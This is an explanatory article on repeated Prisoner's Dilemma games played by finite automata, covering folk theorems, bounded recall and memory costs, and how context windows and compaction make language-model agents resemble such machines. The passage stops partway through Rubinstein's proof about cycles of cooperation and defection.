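# What repeated games between finite automata teach about cooperation among AI agents

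## How does a finite automaton play a repeated game, and is an AI agent one?

In a repeated game, the same players play round after round, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. A finite automaton is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them in response to inputs. Game theorists began using automata to study repeated games in the 1980s, after Robert Aumann proposed them in 1981 as a model of players with limited memory. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that without some such limit, even a simple two-action game repeated a hundred times has so many strategies that their number has more digits than all the books in the world have letters.

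An AI agent here is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model specifies. Like a finite automaton, it picks each move from a record of limited length. If an agent is close enough to an automaton, forty years of theorems may apply when two agents deal with each other repeatedly.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and what a player can guarantee

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player one more point than cooperating whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each, even though they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

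A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. If the game repeats forever and each player cares about its long-run average payoff per round, no finite run of gains or losses affects the score. A player can also threaten to answer one defection with endless defection. The folk theorem describes the many new equilibria that such threats support, including cooperation.

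How much a threat can do depends on the payoff the threatened player can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. Its pure security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee with one fixed action. Its mixed security level is the highest average payoff it can guarantee when it may randomise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both are 1, because a player who always defects never gets less than 1, and randomising cannot earn more than 1 against an opponent who always defects.

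The pure and mixed security levels differ in matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and one of them, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If the matcher always shows the same side, the opponent can win every round by showing the other, so the matcher's pure security level is −1. A matcher who tosses the coin wins half the time whatever the opponent does, so the mixed security level is 0.

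### The machine

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, has each player choose a machine with four parts:

- a finite set of states, Q;
- a starting state in Q;
- an output rule, which assigns an action (C or D) to each state;
- a transition rule, which picks the next state from the current state and the action the opponent has just played.

Computer scientists call this a Moore machine. In each round, both machines play the actions assigned to their current states, then each reads the other's action and moves to its next state. A machine's size is its number of states.

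A machine can be drawn as a diagram with a circle for each state and two arrows leaving each circle, one for each action the opponent may play. Always-cooperate is a single circle marked C, and both arrows lead back to it. Always-defect is the same with a D. Tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, has two circles, one marked C, where it starts, and one marked D. From either circle, the opponent's cooperation leads to C and the opponent's defection leads to D. Grim trigger has the same two circles and the same start, but both arrows from D lead back to D, so it never cooperates again after the opponent defects. Rubinstein also draws a more forgiving machine, which punishes a defection with three rounds of D and then returns to cooperation. It needs four states, one for cooperation and one for each round of punishment.

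A machine has states instead of a memory of the past. According to Neyman, the smallest machine that carries out a strategy has one state for each different continuation of the strategy, meaning each different way of playing on after some history. In that machine, all histories that call for the same future behaviour share a state. Tit for tat has two continuations, so it needs only two states, however long the game has lasted.

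When two machines play each other, their play must eventually repeat. If one has m states and the other n, there are only mn pairs of states they can be in, so some pair must occur twice within the first mn + 1 rounds. Because both machines are deterministic, the rounds from the pair's first appearance up to its second then keep repeating. This cycle is at most mn rounds long. Rubinstein calls the rounds before it the introductory part, and they have no effect on the long-run average payoff.

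When grim trigger plays a two-state machine that alternates between C and D regardless of its opponent's moves, both cooperate in round 1. The alternator defects in round 2, and grim trigger defects in every round from round 3 on. From then on, grim trigger earns 4 and 1 alternately, while the alternator earns 0 and 1, so their averages per round over the cycle are 2.5 and 0.5. The introductory part lasts two rounds and the cycle lasts two more, and together they cover all four possible pairs of states.

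### The best reply to a known machine

A player who knows the opponent's machine can work out the best reply from its diagram. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, set out the method in a short proof of a lemma from Abreu and Rubinstein (1988). In each of the opponent's states, the player has two moves, and each move earns a known payoff and leads to a known next state. Since only the long run counts, the best reply is to find the loop of states with the highest average payoff among those reachable from the start, go there, and stay.

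Against tit for tat there are two places and four moves. At C, the player can cooperate, earn 3 and stay, or defect, earn 4 and send the machine to D. At D, it can defect, earn 1 and stay, or cooperate, earn 0 and send the machine back to C. That gives three loops:

- cooperate at C for ever, worth 3 a round;
- alternate between defecting at C and cooperating at D, worth (4 + 0) / 2 = 2;
- defect at D for ever, worth 1.

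The best reply earns 3, and always-cooperate earns this with a single state. More complex strategies cannot do better, because any repeating route through the map is made up of simple loops, and its average payoff lies between the lowest and highest of their averages. For example, defecting in one round out of every three earns 3, 4 and 0 in turn, an average of 2⅓.

The same method gives the best reply to the other machines:

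| Known machine | States | Average payoffs of its loops | Best reply earns | Smallest best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 4, 3 | 4 | Always-defect |
| Always-defect | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | Always-defect |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 3 | Always-cooperate |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 3, 1, 0 | 3 | Always-cooperate |
| Three-round punisher | 4 | 3, and others of at most 1.75 | 3 | Always-cooperate |

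A best reply never needs more states than the opponent has. Neither the route to the best loop nor the loop itself has to repeat any of the opponent's states, so the player needs at most one state for each of them. Extra memory doesn't help a player who already knows the opponent's diagram, but it may well help one who has to work it out.

In matching pennies, an opponent who has a deterministic machine's diagram can beat it in every state, because each state has a fixed action. The machine then gets only its pure security level of −1, however many states it has. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a known machine can do much better than its pure security level, as tit for tat does, because the best reply to it may be to cooperate.

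### Bounded recall, and three ways to limit memory

A more literal way to limit a strategy's memory is bounded recall, which means that its next action depends only on what happened in the last m rounds. Neyman describes such a strategy as a rule that assigns an action to every possible record of m rounds, together with an invented record to use at the start.

A finite automaton can play any strategy that depends only on the last m rounds. Each state represents one possible record of those rounds, and after each new round the automaton moves to the state whose record drops the oldest entry and adds the newest. A round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes (CC, CD, DC, DD), so recalling m rounds takes at most 4 to the power m states, which is 4 for one round, 16 for two, and 1,048,576 for ten. Some strategies need fewer states. Tit for tat, for example, recalls one round but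 needs only two.

Some finite automata cannot be reproduced by any strategy with bounded recall. One example is a three-state machine that forgives the opponent's first defection and defects forever after the second. Once both sides have cooperated for m rounds after the first defection, the last m rounds are the same as in a game with no defections, however large m is. The machine must respond differently to the next defection in these two games, so a player that recalls only the last m rounds cannot reproduce it. Some theorists let a player recall only the opponent's actions, while others let it recall its own as well. A grim trigger that recalls both needs only one round of recall, because it can defect whenever it defected in the previous round. If it recalls only the opponent's actions, it cannot detect an earlier defection once the opponent has cooperated for m rounds, so it cannot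 keep punishing that defection.

Theorists limit a player's memory in three ways. Neyman lets a player choose any machine up to a given size, with no penalty for the states it uses. Rubinstein allows any finite size but gives players lexicographic preferences, so they care about payoff first and, among machines with equal payoffs, prefer the one with fewer states. Muhammad and Joseph subtract a fixed amount λ from the average payoff for each state, so a machine with two states and an average payoff of 3 is worth 3 − 2λ.

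Suppose a player can earn 3 with two states or 2.9 with one. Under a cap of two states, or under the lexicographic cost, it uses two. Under a per-state cost of λ, it uses one if λ exceeds 0.1. If one state could also earn 3, the capped player would be indifferent, but a player facing either cost would use one state. Rubinstein's cost applies to every state a player keeps, including those that play never reaches. He calls this measure "fairly naive", and Banks and Sundaram later counted the transitions between states too.

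### What an AI agent carries from round to round

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The text it can read at one time is its context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats each possible content of the window as a state. The model moves between states by adding a token, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. With T tokens in the vocabulary and room for K tokens in the window, there are roughly T to the power K states. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that a model with a finite window is equivalent to a finite state machine if it always produces the same output from the same text.

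Strictly speaking, a bare model is a finite automaton. When an agent plays a repeated game, the important factor is which part of the past reaches its context window.

An experimenter can show a model only the last few rounds, which comes close to bounded recall. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play thirty-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against five fixed strategies, fifty games each, with only the ten most recent rounds in the prompt. Different opponents can then look the same, since ten rounds of mutual defection could come from always-defect, tit for tat or a grim trigger that has already been set off. As mutual defections accumulated in games against tit for tat, the model increasingly mistook its opponent for always-defect, and its probability of defecting rose above one half, although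 cooperation was the best reply. The window was not the only cause, because in 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model's reasoning ended on the wrong opponent, it had named the right one earlier.

Deployed agents mostly use methods other than bounded recall when the record grows too long. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, calls the context window a "working memory" and gives its size as a million tokens for the current Claude models. Chat interfaces may manage the window "first in, first out", which is bounded recall. But a developer who sends too long a prompt through the programming interface gets an error message, so long-running agents need some way to shorten the record. Anthropic recommends compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

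*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and similar coding agents. The agent keeps a working state made up of messages, model replies and the results of its actions. When the state outgrows the context window, the agent replaces it with a shorter version, which it later compacts again together with whatever has come in since. The full log may remain in storage, but the model no longer receives it, because summarizing it afresh for every query would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that producing one 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history with Claude Fable 5 costs about $13 and takes 26 minutes.

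This is much closer to a machine's transition rule than a sliding window is, because the next state depends only on the present state and the new input. A summary also lets an agent imitate some machines that a window cannot, such as the three-state machine that forgives exactly one defection. No strategy with bounded recall can reproduce that machine, but an agent can imitate it with a single line in its notes, "has defected once already", as long as the line survives each compaction.

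Operators have some control over how an agent's history is stored, according to the laboratories' developer documentation. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how an operator can keep the latest turns word for word while the model summarises the older ones, so the agent has an exact record of recent turns and a compressed state for the rest. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that "carries forward key prior state and reasoning" and is not meant for people to read, so even the operator cannot inspect the agent's state. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a cruder method that clears old tool results once the context passes a set length.

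Notes can also outlast a conversation. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a model write files that later sessions can read, and it includes a warning to the model that its context "might be reset at any moment". Those files are the only state that carries over between sessions, apart from whatever the operator supplies.

It is unclear how well a summary keeps different histories distinct. Tirmazi and colleagues put a list of 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and stated that they would later ask only whether a given item was on the list. The answers were hardly better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing whether an item is in a set, did far better in the same space. This was a harsh test, and a record of dealings with one partner would be far easier to compress. Still, an agent's operator largely leaves it to a summariser to determine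 which histories share a state, whereas an automaton's designer chooses this directly.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) reports that models recall information less accurately as the context window fills, so an agent's usable memory can be shorter than its window.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Rubinstein's machine plays the same action every time it is in the same state, but a language model usually samples its output, so the same prompt can lead to different moves. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) accounts for this in its definition of an "agentic machine", which consists of a set of states, a function that turns the state into a prompt, and a program that turns the state and the model's reply into the next state. The function and the program are both deterministic, so the only randomness is in the model's reply.

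Neyman shows that machines that randomise are a different kind of player. A one-state machine that tosses a coin every round behaves in a way that no lottery over deterministic machines can reproduce, because each of those would eventually settle into a cycle. In matching pennies, the coin-tosser averages 0 even against an opponent who knows its diagram, whereas a deterministic machine of any size would get −1. Results about exploiting a smaller machine therefore do not automatically carry over to agents that sample. How much sampling protects an agent depends on the probabilities. A model that plays heads 99% of the time can guarantee itself only −0.98.

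The number of states is another difficulty. Zekri and colleagues count 14 states for a toy model with two tokens and a window of three. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, they put the number of possible one-token transitions at about 10 to the power 9,632. A guarantee that play will repeat within the product of two such numbers is of no practical use, because no game will last that long.

The cost of memory also differs, because an agent pays for the length of the text it carries, and the number of states a text can represent grows exponentially with its length. Seven digits can label a million states. A fixed penalty per state would make the millionth state count as much as the second, whereas an agent can double its number of states by storing one more bit. The theory's penalties on states are therefore a poor guide to what memory costs an agent, even if the cost per token is real.

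Most of those states make no difference to play. By Neyman's criterion, two texts that lead to the same behaviour from then on count as one state, so an agent with a vast context window might play like a two-state machine. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) gives some support to this idea outside games. It extracts compact finite-state machines from records of what agents did and uses them to predict an agent's next step and its failures. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared language models' moves in ten-round games with those of always-cooperate, always-defect, tit for tat and win-stay-lose-shift, a rule that repeats a move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Several rules often fitted the same game equally well, and the study treats a match as a resemblance, not as proof of the model's strategy. An agent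 that has only ever met cooperation could be any of several machines, and the difference that matters between them is how they respond to a defection.

A machine with n states cannot count beyond n, and tit for tat cannot distinguish round 5 from round 5,000. Many experiments give the model the round number. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reproduces a prompt that lists the history line by line from "Round 1" to "Round 27", so the model can tell two rounds apart even when the moves leading up to them were identical. An agent whose state includes the round number need never repeat a state, so the argument that play must cycle fails. Das and Dube, by contrast, did not tell their model that the game would end after thirty rounds.

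Some deployed agents can tell how close they are to a limit. Anthropic tells Claude Haiku 4.5, one model still in service on its own platforms, how many tokens it has left, and lets operators give some other models an explicit budget for a task. Knowing how many rounds remain matters more than knowing how many have passed, because a player who knows that a round is the last can defect in it without being punished later.

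Finally, a machine's rules stay fixed for the whole game, while an agent's may change. OpenAI lets developers add tools and change the model's reasoning effort during a conversation. Anthropic lets them replace the instructions for writing summaries, which in effect rewrites the transition rule. Operators control the storage that holds the memory files, and Anthropic advises them to cap the files' size and delete those that have gone unread for a long time. Companies also retire models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is no longer available on Anthropic's own platforms, so an agent that ran on it there now runs on different weights or not at all.

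An update can lower the other player's payoff. Always-cooperate is a best reply to tit for tat and earns 3 a round, but if the update turns tit for tat into always-defect, the same reply earns 0. In principle, the theory would still apply if we counted the operator as part of the machine and every future update as one of its transitions, but nobody could draw the diagram needed to compute a best reply.

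## Which agreements can players with little memory sustain?

The folk theorem describes what players can agree on when nothing limits their memory. It got its name because game theorists knew the result long before anyone published it (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007, *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*). A set of average payoffs, one per player, is feasible if the players can reach it by mixing the outcomes of single rounds in some proportion. Under the theorem, a repeated game has a Nash equilibrium for every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as the others can hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can hold the other to 1, so the theorem covers every mixture of the four outcomes in which both players average at least 1.

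### A machine for every agreement

Muhammad and Joseph prove a version of the theorem for finite automata in games where having more states doesn't reduce a player's payoff. The players agree on a finite cycle of moves. Each player's machine has one state for each step of the cycle, plus one state in which it defects. The machine repeats the cycle as long as the opponent follows it. If the opponent makes any other move, the machine enters the defecting state and never leaves.

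This is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by replacing its machine while the other keeps its own. A replacement that follows the cycle forever earns the same as before. One that departs from the cycle faces defection in every later round and averages at most 1, while the agreement pays at least 1. No equilibrium can pay a player less than 1, because always-defect guarantees that much. The argument about replacements holds from any step of the cycle, so the machines also meet Rubinstein's stricter standard of semi-perfect equilibrium, in which neither player would want to replace its machine at any point along the actual play.

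Steady cooperation is a cycle with one step, (C,C). To sustain it, a machine needs two states, one that cooperates and one that punishes, and this two-state machine is called grim trigger.

One lopsided agreement is to alternate between (C,C) and (D,C), with player 1's move written first. Player 1 earns 3 and 4 in turn, an average of 3.5, while player 2 earns 3 and 0, an average of 1.5. Each machine needs three states. If player 2 defected in the second step, it would earn 1 instead of 0 in that round, but it would then get 1 in every round afterwards, so it does better to accept 1.5. The machines punish any deviation from the agreement, so player 2's machine punishes player 1 even for cooperating in a round when it is supposed to defect.

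| Agreed cycle | Average payoffs | States per machine |
|---|---|---|
| (C,C) | 3 and 3 | 2 |
| (C,C), (D,C) | 3.5 and 1.5 | 3 |
| (C,D), (D,C) | 2 and 2 | 3 |
| (C,C), (D,C), (D,C) | 3.67 and 1 | 4 |
| (C,C) three times, then (D,D) | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 |

The four-state agreement is an equilibrium even though player 2 gets no more from it than from always defecting. Taking turns to exploit each other is also an equilibrium, although both players would do better by always cooperating. The theorem allows unfair and wasteful agreements as well as fair ones. Mailath and Olszewski (2008) write in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* that "the folk theorem is not positive economics", meaning that it does not predict which agreement will arise.

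Steady cooperation needs only two states, so a small memory mainly limits how finely the players can divide the gains. An average of 2.5 each requires a cycle of four rounds, but 2.51 each requires a cycle of 200 rounds and 201 states. Finite machines can't produce some averages at all, because each outcome's share of the rounds in a repeating cycle must be a ratio of whole numbers.

These counts assume that players face no penalty for using more states. With even a small penalty per state, a player will drop a punishment state that it never uses. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010) proves that the full range of payoffs returns as the penalty for memory shrinks towards zero, provided players can choose their machines at random. The floor of 1 is also specific to this game. In matching pennies, a player whose opponent has a far larger machine can get less than its mixed security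 level.

### Patience and credible threats

So far only the long-run average has mattered. Much of the literature instead has players discount the future, so that a point in the next round is worth only δ points now, with δ between 0 and 1. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) works through a Prisoner's Dilemma that is the same as this one with a point subtracted from every payoff. Two grim triggers sustain cooperation there if δ is at least 1/3. By the same calculation, the lopsided cycle needs more patient players, with δ of at least about 0.77. In the rounds when both should cooperate, player 2 can get 4 by defecting, and it has much less to lose in later rounds than a player who expects 3 every time.

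The punisher must also want to carry out the threat. Theorists often ask for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies are in equilibrium after every history, including those in which a player has departed from the agreement. Endless mutual defection meets this standard in the Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round. Burkov and Chaib-draa give a different game in which a player earns −2 a round by punishing and −1 by continuing to cooperate, so grim trigger is an empty threat. The usual remedy is to punish just long enough to cancel the gain from departing and then return to the cycle, which requires extra states to count the rounds of punishment.

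### When the punishment has to fit in the last m rounds

A finite automaton can stay in a punishing state forever, but a player with bounded recall must work out from the last m rounds whether a punishment is under way. In the results below, players recall their own moves as well as their opponents', so grim trigger needs only one round of recall and steady cooperation is easy to sustain.

Taking turns is much harder to sustain. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011), in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, consider players who remember only the last m rounds. Their strategy is to alternate between (C,D) and (D,C) as long as the remembered rounds fit that cycle, and otherwise to defect. Suppose the players remember one round that doesn't fit, followed by m − 1 that do, ending in (D,C). Both should now defect. But if player 1 cooperates instead, the outcome is (C,D), the next step of the cycle.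 The round that didn't fit drops out of memory, and the last m rounds look like an unbroken cycle. Player 1 loses one point this round but then averages 2 a round instead of 1, so it will not carry out the punishment.

Changing the strategy so that the cycle resumes after such a record lets player 2 use the same trick one round earlier. Each further change moves the problem back another round, until no history leads to punishment and the agreement collapses. This happens for every finite m.

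Barlo and colleagues solve the problem by putting a signal into the cycle. The outcome (C,C) differs from (D,D) in both players' moves, so neither player can produce it alone while both are punishing. The cycle opens with at least two rounds of (C,C), followed by at least one of (D,D), and then the remaining outcomes in any order. Players continue the cycle if they can see the signal and everything after it matches the cycle. They also restart it after a long enough run of (D,D). Otherwise they defect. The (D,D) after the opening marks the end of the signal. Without it, one player could prolong the run of (C,C) and the other would not notice the departure.

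Patient players care little about the order of outcomes, so they can come close to any agreement this way. For the lopsided agreement, they might play (C,C) ten times, (D,D) once and (D,C) ten times, for average payoffs of about 3.38 and 1.48. Extending each run of ten rounds to fifty brings the payoffs to 3.48 and 1.50, but the players then have to remember more than a hundred rounds. The three-state machine gets exactly 3.5 and 1.5, so on this measure players need far more memory with bounded recall than with machine states.

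The general result covers any payoffs that give each player more than the others can hold it to with fixed actions. The player knows the others' actions and replies to them, so this limit is not the pure security level. For any margin of error, a single finite memory length m is enough for all such payoffs and all sufficiently patient players. The published version, *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016), extends the result to the lower limit that applies when players can randomise.

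With three or more players, the remembered history must also show who departed from the agreement. Barlo and colleagues construct a three-player game in which the same outcome could result from any one of the players resisting its own punishment. A player can repeat that outcome until it fills everyone's memory, and then nobody can tell whom to punish. Each punishment therefore needs its own signal. Their theorem also requires that feasible payoffs vary enough for the group to punish one player without punishing all the others equally.

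*Repeated games with one-memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) shows that remembering a single round can be enough if the players have a rich choice of actions. For instance, a seller who can charge any price could record the whole history in the distant decimal places of today's price. With two players, the result also requires a common punishment. Players with only a few actions cannot encode the history this way, and in some games every agreement they can sustain with one round of recall is inefficient, meaning that another agreement would be better for all of them.

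Mailath and Olszewski use the calendar instead of a signal. In one of their constructions, players divide the game into blocks of T rounds, and the last round of each block serves as an announcement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players cooperate in that round only if neither has deviated during the block. If both cooperate, the next block follows the cycle; otherwise, they defect throughout it. A single player cannot restore cooperation, because both must cooperate in the announcement round. Players need to recall only T rounds, but they must also know where they are in the block. Barlo and colleagues object that players must then remember the date, which grows without limit. For this scheme, however, a repeating count from 1 to T is enough, and the whole machine has 2T states. Language-model agents whose prompts include the round number already have such a clock.

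Mailath and Olszewski prove their general theorem for three or more players, again for payoffs above what fixed actions can hold a player to.

### When a player misreads a move

For all of these agreements, we have assumed that everyone sees every move correctly. Suppose that two players both cooperate in round 1, but player 1 reads player 2's move as a defection. The effect of this error depends on the machines they use. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its move after earning 3 or 4 and switches after earning 0 or 1.

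| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (C,C), misread by player 1 | (C,C), misread by player 1 |
| 2 | (D,C) | (D,C) |
| 3 | (C,D) | (D,D) |
| 4 | (D,C) | (C,C) |
| 5 | (C,D) | (C,C) |

The tit-for-tat players keep retaliating in turn and average 2 each. A later misreading may restore cooperation or turn the alternation into mutual defection. If each player misreads moves independently with the same small probability, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player then averages 2, however rare the errors are. Grim trigger does worse, because one misreading leads to endless defection and an average of 1.

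Two tit-for-tat players that each misread 1% of moves are no longer in equilibrium, because either would gain by switching to always-cooperate. Always-cooperate averages 2.97 per round against such a player, which defects for only one round after each misreading.

Win-stay lose-shift recovers because both players switch after a round of mutual defection. In round 2, player 1 earns 4 and keeps defecting, while player 2 earns 0 and switches to defection. In round 3, both defect and earn 1, so both cooperate again. With 1% of moves misread, the pair averages about 2.94.

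When the players see different things, neither knows who made the mistake. A player who sees a defection after long cooperation may have misread the move, or the other player may really have defected after misreading an earlier one. If these are equally likely, switching to defection, as win-stay lose-shift does, loses 1.5 points on average compared with unbroken cooperation. Cooperating once more and defecting only if the next move is also a defection loses 2.5. Retaliating does better because, if the other player really has switched to defection, it brings them back to cooperation.

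Against always-defect, win-stay lose-shift keeps returning to cooperation and averages only 0.5, while the defector gets 2.5. But a cooperator earns 3, so a player does worse by exploiting the rule than by cooperating with it. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* notes that win-stay lose-shift is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population using it resists invasion by other strategies, if errors are rare and the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost. When players take turns instead of moving simultaneously, no strategy with one round of memory is both fully cooperative and evolutionarily stable in this sense, and the remaining cooperative equilibria require players to randomise.

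Players can also deal with errors by being more forgiving. Tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes it as much more forgiving than tit for tat under noise while still resistant to exploitation, but it is not very resistant in the game used here. An opponent who defects every other round is never punished and earns 3.5, leaving the forgiving player with 1.5, the same payoffs as in the lopsided agreement.

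Machines with a moderate number of states can perform well. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports tournaments in which 5% of moves were flipped. A sixteen-state machine trained with noise came third, and a four-state machine trained without noise came fifth. The winner, a strategy designed to account for noise, took six times as long to run as the sixteen-state machine.

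Short recall can even be an advantage when players' observations differ. Mailath and Olszewski recount a result of Mailath and Morris about strict equilibria, roughly those in which any deviation, after any history, leaves the player who deviates worse off. Strict equilibria with bounded recall survive small private differences in what the players see, while those with unbounded recall typically do not. Tit for tat recalls only one round but is not strict, because after an error a player gains by cooperating to end the retaliation. The result also requires the players' observations to be highly correlated, so it does not cover the example above, in which one player misreads a move and the other sees it correctly.

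Cooperation can fail even when both players see the same noisy signal. Cole and Kocherlakota found that in some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with such a signal, if both players must always follow the same rule, bounded recall leaves only constant defection, while unlimited recall allows more. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) look for equilibria that hold for all sufficiently patient players, so that the strategies need not be tuned to an exact δ. They obtain a folk theorem for perfect observation. With shared noisy signals, players in these equilibria must generally either avoid randomising in a given round or play an equilibrium of the single-round game.

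### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

Players also need a way to find these strategies. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game played once is PPAD-hard, even with two players. Computer scientists therefore believe that no efficient algorithm exists for it, meaning one whose running time grows only as a power of the size of the game. The folk theorem seems to avoid this difficulty in repeated games, because the players can choose a cycle and a punishment.

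*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) turns the folk theorem into an efficient algorithm for two-player games. The algorithm produces finite-state strategies when players care about average payoffs. Its main task is to compute how low each player can keep the other's payoff. This means solving a game in which one player's loss is the other's gain, for which efficient methods exist.

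Borgs and colleagues show that the method breaks down with three or more players. They use a game in which two players each choose a point in a network and a colour for it. The third player wins if it guesses one of those points or if the colours clash. The first two can hold the third to its lowest possible payoff only if the network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Deciding whether this is possible is a standard hard problem, so computing the harshest punishment is hard too.

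"The Myth of the Folk Theorem" shows that an efficient method for finding equilibria in three-player repeated games would also find them in two-player single-round games. The proof adds a third player, the "kibitzer", to any two-player game. The kibitzer names one of the other players and suggests a different action, and that player pays the kibitzer whatever the suggestion would have gained. The kibitzer can always guarantee itself zero, and the other two can hold it to zero only by playing an equilibrium of the original game. They must therefore play one in every equilibrium of the repeated game. This result, the paper's main one, does not depend on punishments being hard to compute.

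This hardness depends on how the players move and what they can do. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (Roth, Balcan and colleagues, 2009) gives an efficient algorithm for finding approximate equilibria with any number of players when they take turns instead of moving simultaneously.

In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) keep simultaneous moves but change the assumptions about the players. Borgs and colleagues require strategies that run efficiently, but they let players depart from them in ways no efficient program could compute, and they give players no private memory of earlier computations. Halpern and colleagues restrict departures to efficient programs and let players keep a moderate amount of memory. Under these assumptions, they can find approximate equilibria efficiently, provided that secure public-key encryption exists.

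In this equilibrium, players repeat a fixed sequence of moves until one of them departs from it. The others then use their moves to send each other encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number. They use that number to generate coordinated moves that look random to the player they are punishing, who sees every move but cannot break the code.

Halpern and colleagues also give a subgame-perfect version, in which the punishment ends after a while and the players keep changing their keys, so that a lucky guess at one key gains little. The players need enough memory to store keys and random numbers, which grows with the size of the game. A machine with only a few states could not run the scheme.

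## Why can a small cost of memory undo cooperation?

When two grim-trigger players meet, neither ever defects, so neither ever uses its punishment state. If states are free, the idle state does no harm. But if states cost anything at all, a player does better to remove it. What remains is always-cooperate, which still earns 3 a round against grim trigger and has one state instead of two. The other player can then earn 4 by always defecting, and cooperation unravels:

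| Player 1 | Player 2 | Average payoffs | Who gains by changing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Grim trigger | 3 and 3 | Either player, by dropping its punishment state |
| Always-cooperate | Grim trigger | 3 and 3 | Player 2, by always defecting |
| Always-cooperate | Always-defect | 0 and 4 | Player 1, by always defecting |
| Always-defect | Always-defect | 1 and 1 | Nobody |

Tit for tat fails in the same way. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round and never use the state that defects, so either can switch to always cooperating and use one fewer state. The forgiving machine that punishes for three rounds can drop three unused states. The machines used to prove the folk theorem all have the same weakness, because each keeps a separate state for punishing deviations that never happen.

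### Rubinstein's stricter equilibrium

In Rubinstein's 1986 model, the lexicographic cost stands for a tiny fee that players pay in every round for each state they keep. Dropping a state saves its future fees, so a player has reason to reconsider its machine during the game as well as at the start. Rubinstein therefore requires a semi-perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing its machine at any point along the actual play. Each machine must then keep returning to every one of its states, because a player would drop any state it would never use again.

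Muhammad and Joseph use this condition to rule out steady cooperation. Once both players cooperate in every round, either could switch to the one-state machine that always cooperates and still earn 3. In a semi-perfect equilibrium, both machines must therefore already have only one state. But two machines that always cooperate are not in equilibrium, because either player can earn 4 by defecting.

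Other agreements are harder to rule out. Rubinstein first proves that, in equilibrium, no machine is in the same state twice within one cycle of play. Suppose player 1's machine is in the same state at two points in the cycle. Player 2 could then repeat only the rounds between those points, or only the rest of the cycle. If one part gave player 2 a higher average payoff, player 2 would repeat that part forever. If both gave the same average payoff, player 2 could choose a part that needs fewer states. Either way, player 2 has a better machine, so the pair was not in equilibrium.

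He then proves that both players must change their actions at the same moments. The three-round cycle (C,C), (D,C), (C,D), again with player 1's move first, gives each player an average payoff of 2⅓. Player 2 cooperates twice and then defects, which takes only two states. It can stay in its cooperating state after seeing player 1 cooperate and move to its defecting state after seeing player 1 defect. If player 2 used three states to track the rounds, it could therefore drop one, so the agreement is not an equilibrium.

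The lopsided agreement from the previous section, which alternates between (C,C) and (D,C), fails for an even simpler reason. Player 2 cooperates in both rounds, so it can earn the same 1.5 with a one-state automaton that always cooperates.

If both players always change actions in the same rounds, a cycle can contain only (C,C) and (D,D), or only (C,D) and (D,C). Rubinstein rules out every cycle of the first kind except constant defection. For example, in a cycle that alternates between (C,C) and (D,D), each player averages 2. Each machine has one cooperating state and one defecting state, with no spare state for punishment. If a player defects when both should cooperate, the other machine can either move to its defecting state, as it would have done anyway, or stay in its cooperating state. In the first case the defector averages (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, and in the second it can earn 4 in every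 round.

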